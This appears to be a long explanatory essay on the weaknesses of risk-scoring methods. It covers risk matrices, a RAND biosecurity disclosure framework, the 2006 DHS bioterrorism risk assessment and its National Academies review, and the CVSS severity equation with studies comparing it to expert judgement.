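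The ranking also depends on where designers put the category boundaries. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability categories in the drilling example so that each upper limit was a fixed multiple of the one below. Trouble controlling the well ranked first of the three outcomes with a multiple of 2.15, last with 2.20 and second with 2.25. When they redrew the cost categories in the same way, with scores numbered in the usual direction, the ranking held steady, so the instability isn't universal. Still, a ranking is hard to defend when it depends on the choice between 2.15 and 2.20 and nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other.

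The direction of the numbering also affects the ranking. Some companies give 1 to the worst category instead of the best, so the lowest product marks the greatest risk. In the drilling example, this reverses the priorities, putting the blowout first at 5, severe fluid losses second at 6 and well control last at 8. Of the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five numbered their scales this way, and all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules.

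Raters compress the scale further by avoiding its ends. Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) with Evans, found that 75% of the scores in a set of information-technology projects were a 3 or a 4. In the six oil-industry papers with enough data, Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of probability scores fell between the extremes, compared with only 52% of consequence scores. Some of those hazards may have been moderate, but a five-point scale can't separate many risks if raters mainly use two of its points.

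### A catastrophe that ranks below an accident

Suppose risk A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and risk B has a 1 in 2 chance each year of killing 10. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected 1,000 deaths a year for A and 5 for B, a 200-fold difference.

An analyst scores A and B with the likelihood categories from the UK's National Risk Register. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) lists these as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. A falls in the lowest category and scores 1, while B falls in the highest and scores 5. If 10 to 99 deaths score 2 for consequences and 10,000 or more score 5, A gets 1 × 5 = 5 and B gets 5 × 2 = 10, so B outranks A. Adding the scores instead doesn't help, since A gets 6 and B gets 7.

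More deaths wouldn't raise A's score either. An event with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected toll of eight million deaths a year, but it still scores 5, the maximum for the lowest likelihood category. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a method for assessing attacks on AI systems, classes a product of 5 as low and a product of 10 as medium.

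If a rater who dislikes extreme scores wrongly gives A a 2 for likelihood, A ties with B at 10, and this error improves the ranking.

### What logarithmic categories repair

The usual remedy is to make the categories logarithmic, so that each covers a range several times higher than the one below. The UK's likelihood categories already increase by a factor of five, and the death categories in the example by a factor of ten. B still ranked highest, so logarithmic categories aren't enough by themselves.

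The rule for combining the probability and severity scores has to suit the scale. If each extra point represents a tenfold increase, adding the scores corresponds to multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, while multiplying the scores has no particular meaning. The scale also has to extend far enough to distinguish 10,000 deaths from 10 million.

Suppose the likelihood scale has four tenfold categories, from 1 in 10,000 up to certainty, which gives A a 1 and B a 4. A consequence scale with eight tenfold categories, from a single death up to 100 million, gives A an 8 and B a 2. The results can be compared with those from a scale that stops at "10,000 or more":

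| Consequence scale | Rule | A | B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at "10,000 or more" | Multiply | 5 | 8 | B |
| Stops at "10,000 or more" | Add | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Up to 100 million | Multiply | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Up to 100 million | Add | 9 | 6 | A |

Only the last row has the order right. Its gap of three points also roughly reflects the size of the difference, since three tenfold steps would be a factor of 1,000 and the real factor is 200.

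The matrix is imprecise because its categories are wide. As BCS's *risk assessment frames of reference* points out, a scale with tenfold steps gives losses of $12,000 and $95,000 the same score. In a matrix with such steps on both axes, expected losses within a single cell can differ by nearly a factor of 100. A risk that totals one point less than another can still be up to ten times larger. If the totals differ by two points or more, the risk with the higher total is always larger, provided that every category has both an upper and a lower limit.

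Ten tenfold categories of deaths would cover everyone alive, but probability has no natural lower limit. If the bottom category is "less than 1 in 1,000", A falls in the same cell as an event with a one in a billion chance of killing 10 million people, although their expected tolls are 1,000 deaths a year and one death a century. Setting a lower limit for the category separates the two events and also removes the conflict over the bottom row of Cox's grid. If the lowest category covers only chances between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, a cell for 10 million deaths or more contains no negligible risks, and a designer can colour it red without contradicting the formula.

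People can also misread a logarithmic scale. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so with logarithmic ones. Labels of 1 to 5 make this mistake more likely because they look like equal steps.

### A matrix for biosecurity research in 2025

Biosecurity researchers still use the five-by-five grid. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, adopted one for deciding whether to publish its own findings. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes this grid, which deals with information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information.

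The lead researcher fills in a short form alongside the project proposal and a longer one after the project starts. Four questions ask for likelihoods from 1, "almost no chance", to 5, "almost certainly". Another four produce consequence scores from 1, "negligible impact", to 5, "catastrophic impact". The team averages each set, converts the averages into what the framework calls anchored scores, and looks up the pair in the matrix. For instance, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 put a study at intermediate risk, which means the team should continue the research but publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. At the end of the project, the team fills in both forms again in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

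Averaging is a poor way to combine consequence ratings for catastrophes. Three ratings of 2 and one of 5 average 2.75, so the average largely hides the most alarming rating before the team uses the matrix.

The likelihood scale is also coarse at the bottom. It comes from a US intelligence directive that assigns percentage ranges to seven phrases, and Atanda and colleagues merged the lowest two and the highest two to get five levels. In the directive, "almost no chance" means 1% to 5% and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A finding with a 15% chance of enabling an attack therefore gets a 1, and a finding with a 0.01% chance, which is 1,500 times lower, presumably gets a 1 too.

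Citing Cox, Atanda and colleagues themselves warned that the matrix is least reliable for small probabilities, where 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same category even though the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Unlikely but severe events can receive the same intermediate risk rating as threats of little concern. For such events, they recommended especially careful judgement, perhaps with a direct calculation of expected harm and a comparison with other unlikely but grave events.

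The advice is good, but an analyst who follows it needs the probability estimates that the matrix was supposed to make unnecessary, and needs them for the cases that a biosecurity centre has most reason to fear. The framework probably works better in practice than its matrix does, because the organisation's leaders also read the researchers' written answers, can call in independent experts, and treat the colour as the main consideration but not the only one. RAND tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects. These trials can show whether researchers understand the questions, but not whether the most dangerous findings end up in the right cells.

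### Do the usual defences hold up?

Defenders of risk matrices say that they make risks easy to communicate. Sutherland and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with a total of 2,699 people. In one, 1,426 people in the UK saw two hypothetical flood risks, either on one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph. They answered simple questions about each risk and then 18 harder ones that involved comparing risks on scales with unequal steps. Matrices were not always better than text. According to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research, people using a standard matrix got only 7 of the 18 comparisons right.

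In the second experiment, people understood the matrix better when its labels rose in the same way as the quantities, as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 do. But the Winton Centre found that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. A manager with the same bias might spend money on moving a risk slightly, from yellow to green, when the same sum would have bought a much larger reduction within red. The participants were members of the public, so professionals who use matrices every week may do better on the comparisons, but the finding about numerate people gives little reason to expect them to be less biased by colour.

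The labels also mean different things to different people. Thomas and colleagues found one oil-industry paper in which "frequent" meant more than once a year and another in which it meant more than once in ten years. They also cited an experiment in which people gave "very likely" values between 43% and 99%, even though their guidelines defined it as a probability above 90%. Two managers can therefore agree on a risk's cell in the matrix while understanding the risk quite differently.

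Speed is a better argument for the matrix, but the grid itself saves little time. The international standard on risk assessment lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths of a matrix, and someone with more than a thousand AI tools to sort can't commission a full study of each. But Atanda and colleagues estimated that their short form takes half an hour and their long one an hour, and researchers spend nearly all of that time thinking about their project. Writing down "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" instead of a score of "1" would add a few minutes. A quick method is also useful for sorting only if its mistakes do little harm, and the mistakes here include ranking a rare catastrophe at the bottom.

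The most serious defence of the matrix is that nobody has the data for anything better. No one can say from experience whether the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a precise figure would look more reliable than it is. Krisper, who wants to replace matrices with probability ranges, replies that putting an event in a category hides the uncertainty. A rater torn between three categories has to choose one, and the next reader can't tell that the rater was unsure.

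Choosing a category also requires a probability estimate whenever the categories have numerical limits. Someone who places A below 0.2% has already judged its probability, but the matrix records only which side of the limit it fell on. A rough estimate is often enough to rank the risks. If the real chance of A were one in a million, a hundred times lower than the analyst believed, A would still cause an expected 10 deaths a year, twice as many as B.

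Some critics and defenders of risk matrices disagree less than they seem to. Vatanpour and colleagues wanted to keep matrices but let them inform decisions rather than drive them. Thomas and colleagues thought that nobody should use a matrix for any decision of consequence, but allowed that it may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people to discuss their risks will help. A team could have that discussion without a matrix. If it wants to keep the matrix, it can write each risk's estimated probability and number of deaths beside its name in the grid, so that anyone who compares A with B will see the problem.

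## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and its review

In its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranked 28 biological agents (germs and toxins that terrorists might use) by expected deaths. DHS estimated how likely biological attacks were and how many people they would kill, which is the main alternative to sorting attacks into categories with a risk matrix.

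DHS also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the council's committee criticised mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and the way DHS had modelled terrorists. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected these faults. DHS disputed much of the review, and the central disagreement applies to any score that includes the likelihood of an attack.

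### An event tree for an attack

The method comes from nuclear safety. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that engineers cannot estimate their probability from past cases. Instead, they divide an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one. They draw the steps as an event tree, in which each point branches into the possible next events. A complete route through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its branches.

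Suppose a terrorist group is choosing between two imaginary agents, X and Y, and experts estimate a 20% chance that it picks X and an 80% chance that it picks Y. An attack with Y has a 5% chance of getting through all the later steps and would then kill 1,000 people, so its expected toll is 50 deaths. An attack with X has a 10% chance and would kill 400, so its expected toll is 40. Weighted by the chance that the group picks each agent, Y contributes 40 expected deaths and X contributes 8, for a total of 48.

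The real tree had 17 stages, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Academies' review. Twelve were decisions by the attackers, such as what type of target to choose, and five were chances for the authorities to stop or detect the attack. In principle, the tree allowed about a billion routes. Many ended early, for instance because the attackers failed to make the agent, but the largest tree for a single agent still had 192,928 scenarios.

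If terrorists used a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a toll of tens of thousands of deaths or more. At that probability, a scenario with 50,000 deaths adds 0.000005 deaths to the agent's expected toll. An agent's rank therefore depended on the sum of a great many tiny contributions, none of which anyone could check against experience.

Experts supplied the probabilities. Most of them worked for the contractor, Battelle, although DHS said it also drew on intelligence analysts for the terrorists' decisions. DHS wanted a range as well as a best estimate for each branch. A computer then drew 500 versions of each agent's tree from those ranges and calculated the expected deaths in each version. The final chart showed the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles for every agent.

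### One question for 896 branches

The choice of agent came third in the tree, after four frequencies of attack and eight types of target. The attackers could therefore pick one of 28 agents at each of 32 points, which made 896 branches. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, Washburn (2008), a retired professor of operations research whom the committee had invited to write an assessment, sympathised with DHS for not holding 896 interviews but doubted the shortcut it took.

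DHS asked the experts for a single "input regarding known preferences of terrorists" for each agent. It used that figure at all 32 points, except where an agent was impossible, and rescaled the figures at each point to add up to 1. Washburn warned that experts might interpret the question differently, with one giving the probability that terrorists will choose an agent and another rating how much terrorists would like to have it.

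The rescaling also changes the experts' answers. If X were impossible to use against half of the targets, Y would get 100% there and 80% elsewhere. With both halves equally likely, Y's overall probability would be 90%, although the expert had said 80%. DHS then adjusted the inputs again with formulas that accounted for each agent's lethality, among other things. Washburn pointed out that an expert who had already considered lethality wouldn't know whether to compensate for this adjustment.

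These inputs mattered a great deal, because the three agents most likely to be selected had a combined probability of 80%. The National Academies wanted DHS to print each agent's selection probability beside its risk, so that readers could see how much the agent's rank depended on the experts' views about terrorists.

### Shares of an undisclosed total

DHS divided each result by the total risk, so the means for the 28 agents added up to 1. In the example with two agents, Y would get 0.83 and X 0.17. DHS did not publish the total, so nobody could turn the shares back into deaths. The committee imagined cheap detectors and fast quarantines that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds. In the example, the total would fall from 48 to 16, but the shares would stay the same.

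In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that the White House had asked for relative risk and that removing the normalisation would take the "push of a button". Relative risk is enough for an official who only has to decide which agent to study first, but not for one who has to decide whether any of the research is worth its cost.

The normalisation also came up in the dispute over mathematical errors. One formula was meant to give the expected number of successful attacks in a series that continues until the authorities stop it. If each further attack succeeds with a probability of 0.9, the answer is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the contractor's corrected version gave 91. DHS called the original mistake typographical and said it had no effect, because the factor cancelled out when DHS divided by the total. That is true only if the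 factor was the same for every agent. DHS's defence also relies on normalisation, the practice the committee most wanted it to abandon.

The committee also considered the ranges around the experts' probabilities unnecessary. If a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance, the expected deaths are the same as with a flat 20%. DHS answered that without the ranges, leaders would have taken the ranking of the 28 agents as certain. This is a good reason to show uncertainty, but the chart showed only part of it. Washburn noted that the bars reflected the experts' doubts about the probabilities but not the randomness of the attacks themselves. If experts were sure that an agent had a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people, its bar would be a single point at 10,000 expected deaths.

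### An opponent who watches the defences

The committee objected mainly to how DHS had modelled the twelve stages at which terrorists make decisions. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, objected that DHS had treated these decisions as random events. Terrorists may switch from hijacking planes to bombing them when airports improve their screening, whereas a pump doesn't fail more often because engineers have strengthened the pipe next to it. In DHS's model, the probability of terrorists choosing an agent would not have changed even if scientists had found that it was far deadlier than anyone thought.

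In the example with X and Y, suppose the government can afford either a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths from Y or detectors that halve the deaths from both agents. The table gives the expected deaths per attempted attack.

| Defence | Choice fixed at 80% Y and 20% X | Attackers choose the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 50 |
| Vaccine against Y | 12 | 40 |
| Detectors | 24 | 25 |

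The detectors are a better purchase than the vaccine against attackers who know about the vaccine. It doesn't protect against X, so those attackers will use X and cause 40 expected deaths. The vaccine looks twice as good as the detectors when the probabilities are held fixed.

The committee concluded that analysts should calculate the probabilities of attackers' choices rather than ask experts for them. It proposed three kinds of model that do this. In the simplest, the Bioterrorist Decision Model, analysts keep the event tree but assume that attackers choose the option with the highest expected damage at each decision, instead of assigning probabilities to the options.

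The second kind adapts models that the US military had used to plan its own attacks. The government first chooses defences that it can afford. The attackers see them and choose the most damaging attack within their own means, and the government then uses what it bought to limit the damage. A computer searches for the set of defences that minimises the damage from the worst remaining attack. The attackers can also divide their effort among several attacks, and the model then calculates the proportions, which experts would otherwise have to guess.

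The third kind uses game theory and allows for uncertainty about how much damage each attack would do. Analysts generate many possible sets of outcomes and count how often each decision turns out to be the best. This keeps them from overlooking a threat that is almost as bad as the worst one. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as a cheap way to find what planners have missed. It warned that red teaming does not show how to divide a budget.

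There was little evidence that any of these models predict what terrorists do. As validation of the military approach, the National Academies cited in an appendix more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure by officers and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School. Those studies show that analysts can run the models on real problems, but they don't test whether attackers choose as the models assume. The committee also accepted that each of its proposals might be inadequate on its own.

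### What the attackers know

DHS replied with the strong objection that the proposed models assume terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. Biological attacks involve many complicated steps, and even the US government could not always predict the consequences after a decade of modelling. Terrorists' choices depend on how much harm they believe they will do, and there is less evidence about those beliefs than about their actions. DHS added that terrorist groups' complex aims are hard to reduce to a single quantity.

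The committee had chosen the worst case deliberately. If the defender wants to minimise deaths but the attackers are not trying to maximise them, or misjudge which agent is deadlier, fewer people die than the model predicts. This makes the result a useful upper limit, but planning for it can waste money. If the group in the example never hears about the vaccine and uses Y anyway, the expected toll is 5 with the vaccine and 25 with the detectors.

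The vaccine is therefore the better choice unless the group has more than a 57% chance of noticing it and switching to X. At 57%, the expected toll with the vaccine is 0.57 × 40 + 0.43 × 5, or about 25, the same as with the detectors. Someone still has to estimate whether the attackers would notice and switch, but that is a narrower question than which agent they will choose, and intelligence about what a group reads or whom it employs might help to answer it.

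DHS also denied that it had ignored terrorists' ability to reason. It said its analysts had considered what terrorists want and how they decide before giving their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had said in a 2007 meeting that an analyst could do this. The committee was sceptical in its final report, because an expert would have to think through every alternative and outcome in the terrorists' decision, and it saw no evidence of such an analysis. Even an excellent estimate would also go out of date when the defences changed.

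Defenders of the method accepted that last point. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) called adaptive terrorists a major challenge and thought that game theory might help, but they still considered probabilities useful. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. Two of his co-authors, Ezell and von Winterfeldt, had already made the argument in a note that DHS commissioned and published with its reply (DHS, 2008). They proposed that experts estimate the probabilities under current defences, then revise them when the government introduces new defences. In their view, this was no different in principle from estimating the chance of an earthquake or an engineering failure, because every probability depends on what people know at the time. They admitted that absolute probabilities of attack are very difficult to judge, but thought that experts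 could often compare the probabilities of two kinds of attack.

Their procedure seems reasonable for describing the present risk or checking one new defence, but it is much less practical for choosing among many. Ten possible measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, and experts can't re-estimate the probabilities for every branch of the tree for each combination. A model of the attackers' response can evaluate all the combinations, although its results are only as good as its assumption about what the attackers want and know.

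Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and similar methods are useful for terrorism, and two had reservations about relying on them alone. Because the specialists did not necessarily know the DHS assessment, the questions were about the methods in general, and their answers could not show whether DHS had applied them well.

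Alongside the event tree, DHS had also run a simpler analysis, which confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This agreement suggests the ranking didn't depend much on the event tree's more elaborate mathematics. It is weak evidence that the ranking was correct, particularly if both analyses used the same opinions about terrorists.

### Should officials have stopped using it?

The National Academies wanted DHS to stop using the assessment because its faults could have distorted the ranking by an amount nobody could determine. DHS was surprised, since the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in a 2007 interim report. The committee said it had received the full assessment only after that report. According to DHS, the chair and another key member had received copies about three months before the interim report came out.

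DHS also said the committee had reviewed the wrong epidemic model. The committee had criticised the model as too complex for the available data, but DHS said it was a proposal for the 2008 edition. The 2006 assessment had used a model of that type for only six of the 28 agents. If DHS was right, that criticism is much weaker. The objection to fixed probabilities doesn't depend on which epidemic model the committee reviewed, however, and is most serious when officials use the ranking to choose defences.

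### When threat and vulnerability rise together

The simpler formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, has a similar problem. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) examined a framework that DHS used to protect infrastructure and argued that such formulas can misdirect spending. One reason is that attackers look for weak targets, so threat and vulnerability tend to be high in the same places.

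Suppose a company has many sites. At half of them the guards are poor and attackers know it, so threat and vulnerability are both 0.9. At the other half both are 0.1. The product of threat and vulnerability is 0.81 at the weak sites and 0.01 at the strong ones, so its average is 0.41. An analyst who multiplies the company-wide averages, which are 0.5 each, gets only 0.25. The missing 0.16 is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and can't be calculated from their separate averages.

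The formula can also overstate the risk. A second company puts its best guards at the sites attackers want most. Half of its sites have a threat of 0.9 and a vulnerability of 0.1, and the other half have the reverse. The averages are again 0.5 and the formula gives 0.25, but the true figure is 0.09 at every site. If a successful attack would kill 100 people at one of the first company's sites and 200 at one of the second's, the formula gives 25 expected deaths per site for the first company and 50 for the second. The correct figures are 41 and 18, so the formula ranks the two companies in the wrong order.

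Scoring each site separately would solve the problem in this example, but it doesn't help when the two quantities vary together at a single site for reasons the analyst can't see. If an employee has sold a building's plans, attackers are more likely both to try and to succeed, but an analyst who doesn't know about the sale can use only the averages.

Cox's preferred alternative resembles the committee's. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him recommending models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence on that basis.

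### Later changes and a second review

In October 2008 DHS promised, in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, to adopt all recommendations that were "credible, substantiated and actionable". According to its technical review, it had already corrected the formula for repeated attacks and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture for the 2008 edition. It planned to start exploring models of the attackers' decisions in the 2009 financial year. It still reported relative risk, using an improved calculation that Pollock had helped to develop.

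In 2010 another National Research Council committee, the one that rejected the product formula for calculating terrorism risk, published its review of risk analysis across DHS. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* recounts that the committee found no DHS method for terrorism that was yet good enough to support decisions, and adds that no news reports about the review could be found.

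## The Common Vulnerability Scoring System and its tests against experts

There have been too few biological attacks to check the US government's ranking of biological agents against them, but software security has far more cases. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the field's most widely used score, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and some researchers now apply it to attacks on language models. Researchers have found that CVSS scores match the opinions of the experts who maintain the system much better than they match records of what attackers did next.

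A US government advisory council commissioned CVSS in 2003. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, has owned it since 2005, and volunteers in the CVSS Special Interest Group maintain it. Security specialists call each flaw a "vulnerability", which can be confusing because a CVSS score covers both how easily someone can exploit the flaw and how much damage they could do.

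### From eight ratings to one number

Under version 3, released in 2015, an analyst picks one option for each of eight ratings. Each option stands for a fixed number, except in the scope rating.

| Rating | What the analyst decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
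| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage can cross a security boundary | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three ratings) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

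NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, sets out the arithmetic. If scope is unchanged, it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Score = impact + exploitability

The score can't exceed 10, and the calculator rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

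The most common combination of metric values in the database in early 2021 described a flaw that anyone on the network can exploit easily, without an account or any help from a user, and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. CVSS rates scores of 9.0 and above as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and 0.1 to 3.9 as low. If a user has to open a file first, the last 0.85 in the exploitability formula becomes 0.62, and the score drops to 8.8, which changes the rating from critical to high.

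Each additional kind of damage adds less to the score. A total loss of confidentiality adds 3.6 points, a total loss of integrity then adds 1.6, and a total loss of availability after that adds only 0.7. Because the equation adds impact to exploitability instead of multiplying them, a flaw that could do maximum damage scores 6.0 even if it is rated as hard as possible to exploit on every metric.

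If scope is changed, low and high privileges count for 0.68 and 0.5, and the whole score grows by 8%. The impact formula also becomes 7.52 × (*x* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*x* − 0.02)¹⁵, where *x* is the part in square brackets above. The term with the 15th power has almost no effect on mild flaws but lowers the impact of the worst ones by about 0.6 points. The official specification doesn't explain this term or any of the constants.

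### Where the equation came from

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8409), describes how the equation was developed. In 2014 and 2015 the interest group collected real flaws, rated them on the eight scales and labelled each one low, medium-low, medium-high, high or critical. It then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put every labelled flaw in the right range of scores. There were five labels but only four ranges, so the mathematicians could put a medium-low flaw in either low or medium, and a medium-high one in either medium or high. Finally, group members checked some of the scores the equation gave to other combinations of ratings. There are 2,592 possible combinations in all.

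The constants are therefore not measurements. An adjacent network gets 0.62 because that number helped the equation to reproduce the labels.

The mathematicians could not make every score fall within the range for its label. The specification gives an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, which is the furthest any labelled flaw's score fell outside its range. A flaw labelled high with a score of 9.3 has a deviation of 0.4, because the range for high ends at 8.9. A flaw labelled high with a score of 7.1 has no deviation, even if the experts thought it belonged near the top of the range. The group didn't publish the data behind the 0.5, so outsiders could not reproduce it.

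Critics, including Spring himself, had objected that the options are only ordered categories and that nothing justifies turning them into numbers and multiplying them. Mell and colleagues agreed that such arithmetic is usually invalid, but argued that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws and the ranking matches expert judgement. This defence needed evidence, which they set out to collect.

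### Twelve experts and 66 kinds of flaw

The researchers began with the 66 combinations of ratings that occurred most often in the National Vulnerability Database in January 2021. These covered 90% of the 73,446 flaws that the database had scored with version 3.1. Twelve members of the interest group used a program to compare the combinations two at a time, judging whether the first was much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the second. The researchers told the experts to follow their own opinions, not the existing scores.

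The program kept a sorted list for each expert. To place each new combination, the expert compared it with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This method let the experts skip most of the 2,145 possible pairs, but the work still took 3.5 hours on average.

The program saved the answers as a constraint graph, in which each combination is a point and an arrow runs from the more severe combination to the less severe one. A label on each arrow records whether the difference is large, small or zero. If one combination is more severe than a second, and the second is more severe than a third, the graph implies that the first is more severe than the third, even if nobody compared those two directly.

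On average, two experts disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of flaws. They ranked the flaws in opposite orders for 14.4% of pairs, and for the other 8.1% one expert called the flaws equal and the other did not.

One expert seemed at first to disagree with colleagues on 82.1% of pairs, and had ranked some of the most dangerous combinations lowest. This expert had entered every comparison backwards. After the researchers checked with the expert and reversed the comparisons, the disagreement rate fell to 25.8%.

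Another expert finished in only 43 minutes and disagreed with the rest on 35.2% of pairs. This expert offered to start again, spent 48 minutes on the second attempt and disagreed with the others on 32.7% of pairs. The two attempts differed from each other on 27.9% of pairs, more than the average difference between two experts. The researchers ran the full analysis with the first attempt, the second and a merged version. The main results changed by at most 0.04, so they kept the first. Keeping the expert's answers was sensible, because leaving them out would have made the panel look more united than it was.

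### Merging the opinions

The researchers then combined the twelve graphs by a vote on every pair of flaws. They treated a "more severe" vote and a "less severe" vote as a disagreement that amounts to "equal", so they replaced the two with a single "equal" vote. For example, if four experts say that a flaw is less severe than another, two say equal and four say more severe, the result is six votes for "equal".

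They added the results to a new graph one by one, starting with those that had the most votes. If a new result contradicted earlier ones, for instance by making flaw A worse than B when B was already worse than C and C worse than A, they discarded it because it had weaker support. This happened to 130 of the 2,145 pairs. The final graph sorted the 66 combinations into 16 groups, and the panel judged all the flaws in a group to be equally severe.

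The graph orders groups of flaws by severity but does not give them scores. The researchers called a set of scores a consistent scoring system if flaws in the same group share a score, worse groups score higher, and a "much more severe" group scores higher by at least a fixed margin. Many systems meet these conditions, and the researchers looked for the one closest to CVSS.

Suppose the experts put three flaws in one group, and CVSS gives them 7.5, 7.5 and 8.1. A system consistent with the experts would give all three the same score. Using the median, 7.5, minimizes the average distance from the CVSS scores, at 0.2 points. Using the midpoint, 7.8, minimizes the largest distance, at 0.3 points. The researchers used the median to measure the average distance and the midpoint to measure the maximum. They moved any score that broke the order to the nearest permitted value.

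Across the 66 combinations, the CVSS scores differed from those of the nearest consistent system by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most. The 0.5 in the specification measures distance from a severity range, so the comparable figure is 0.20, which came from a single combination. CVSS scored that combination 6.8 (medium), while the consistent system scored it 7.2 (high). The other 65 combinations had the same severity level under both systems.

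### How much the small distances prove

The fit is close, but the method favors CVSS because the researchers measured its distance to the nearest scoring system they could find that agrees with the panel. They also did not test a simpler formula, so it is unclear whether the complex CVSS equation does better than, say, a weighted sum.

To see how much the result depended on individual experts, they repeated the calculation, leaving out one expert at a time. The average distance stayed at 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the maximum rose to 0.52. They gave 0.11 to 0.15 as the 95% range for the true average distance, but this is only one standard deviation either way, which covers about 68% under their assumption of a normal distribution. The 95% range would be roughly 0.09 to 0.17, which would still indicate a good fit.

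A rank correlation would also have suited Mell and colleagues' argument better than distances in points. They defended the equation by arguing that people need only the order of the scores, whereas a distance has a clear meaning only if a tenth of a point means the same everywhere on the scale.

The twelve experts belong to the group that maintains CVSS, and all twelve are co-authors of the report. Mell also co-wrote the guide to version 2. This overlap is acceptable because the study's stated question was whether the equation reflects the maintainers' opinion, and people outside the group couldn't have answered it. But people who have worked with CVSS for years have probably absorbed its view of what makes a flaw serious, even if they try to ignore its scores. The study shows that the equation matches their opinion, but it cannot show that their opinion is accurate because it contains no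 data on the harm that any flaw caused.

The fit improved as the researchers added experts, which they attributed to the wisdom of crowds. Larger panels cancel out individual errors, such as pressing the wrong button or rating carelessly, but not mistakes the experts share.

The other 2,430 combinations with a score above zero remain untested. They account for only a tenth of flaws, but these flaws are unusual, and analysts have the least experience with them.

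### The same flaw, rated by 196 people

The NIST experts compared sets of ratings that someone else had already chosen. In practice, an analyst has to choose the ratings based on a description of the flaw, and most of the problems arise at this step.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each scored four flaws from a set of eight. The researchers chose common types of flaw and focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, metrics that experienced users had described as troublesome. The results therefore show how much raters disagree on common problem cases, and agreement across all ratings may be higher.

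They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers vary as much as random ones would.

| Flaw | Rating | Commonest answer | Main alternative | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Attack vector | Network, about 70% | Local, about 30% | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | Local, about 60% | Network, about 40% | 0.21 |
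| Interception of network traffic | Attack vector | Network, about 60% | Adjacent, nearly 30% | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required, 76% | None, 24% | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required, 58% | None, 42% | 0.02 |
| Five different flaws | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed, about 40% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

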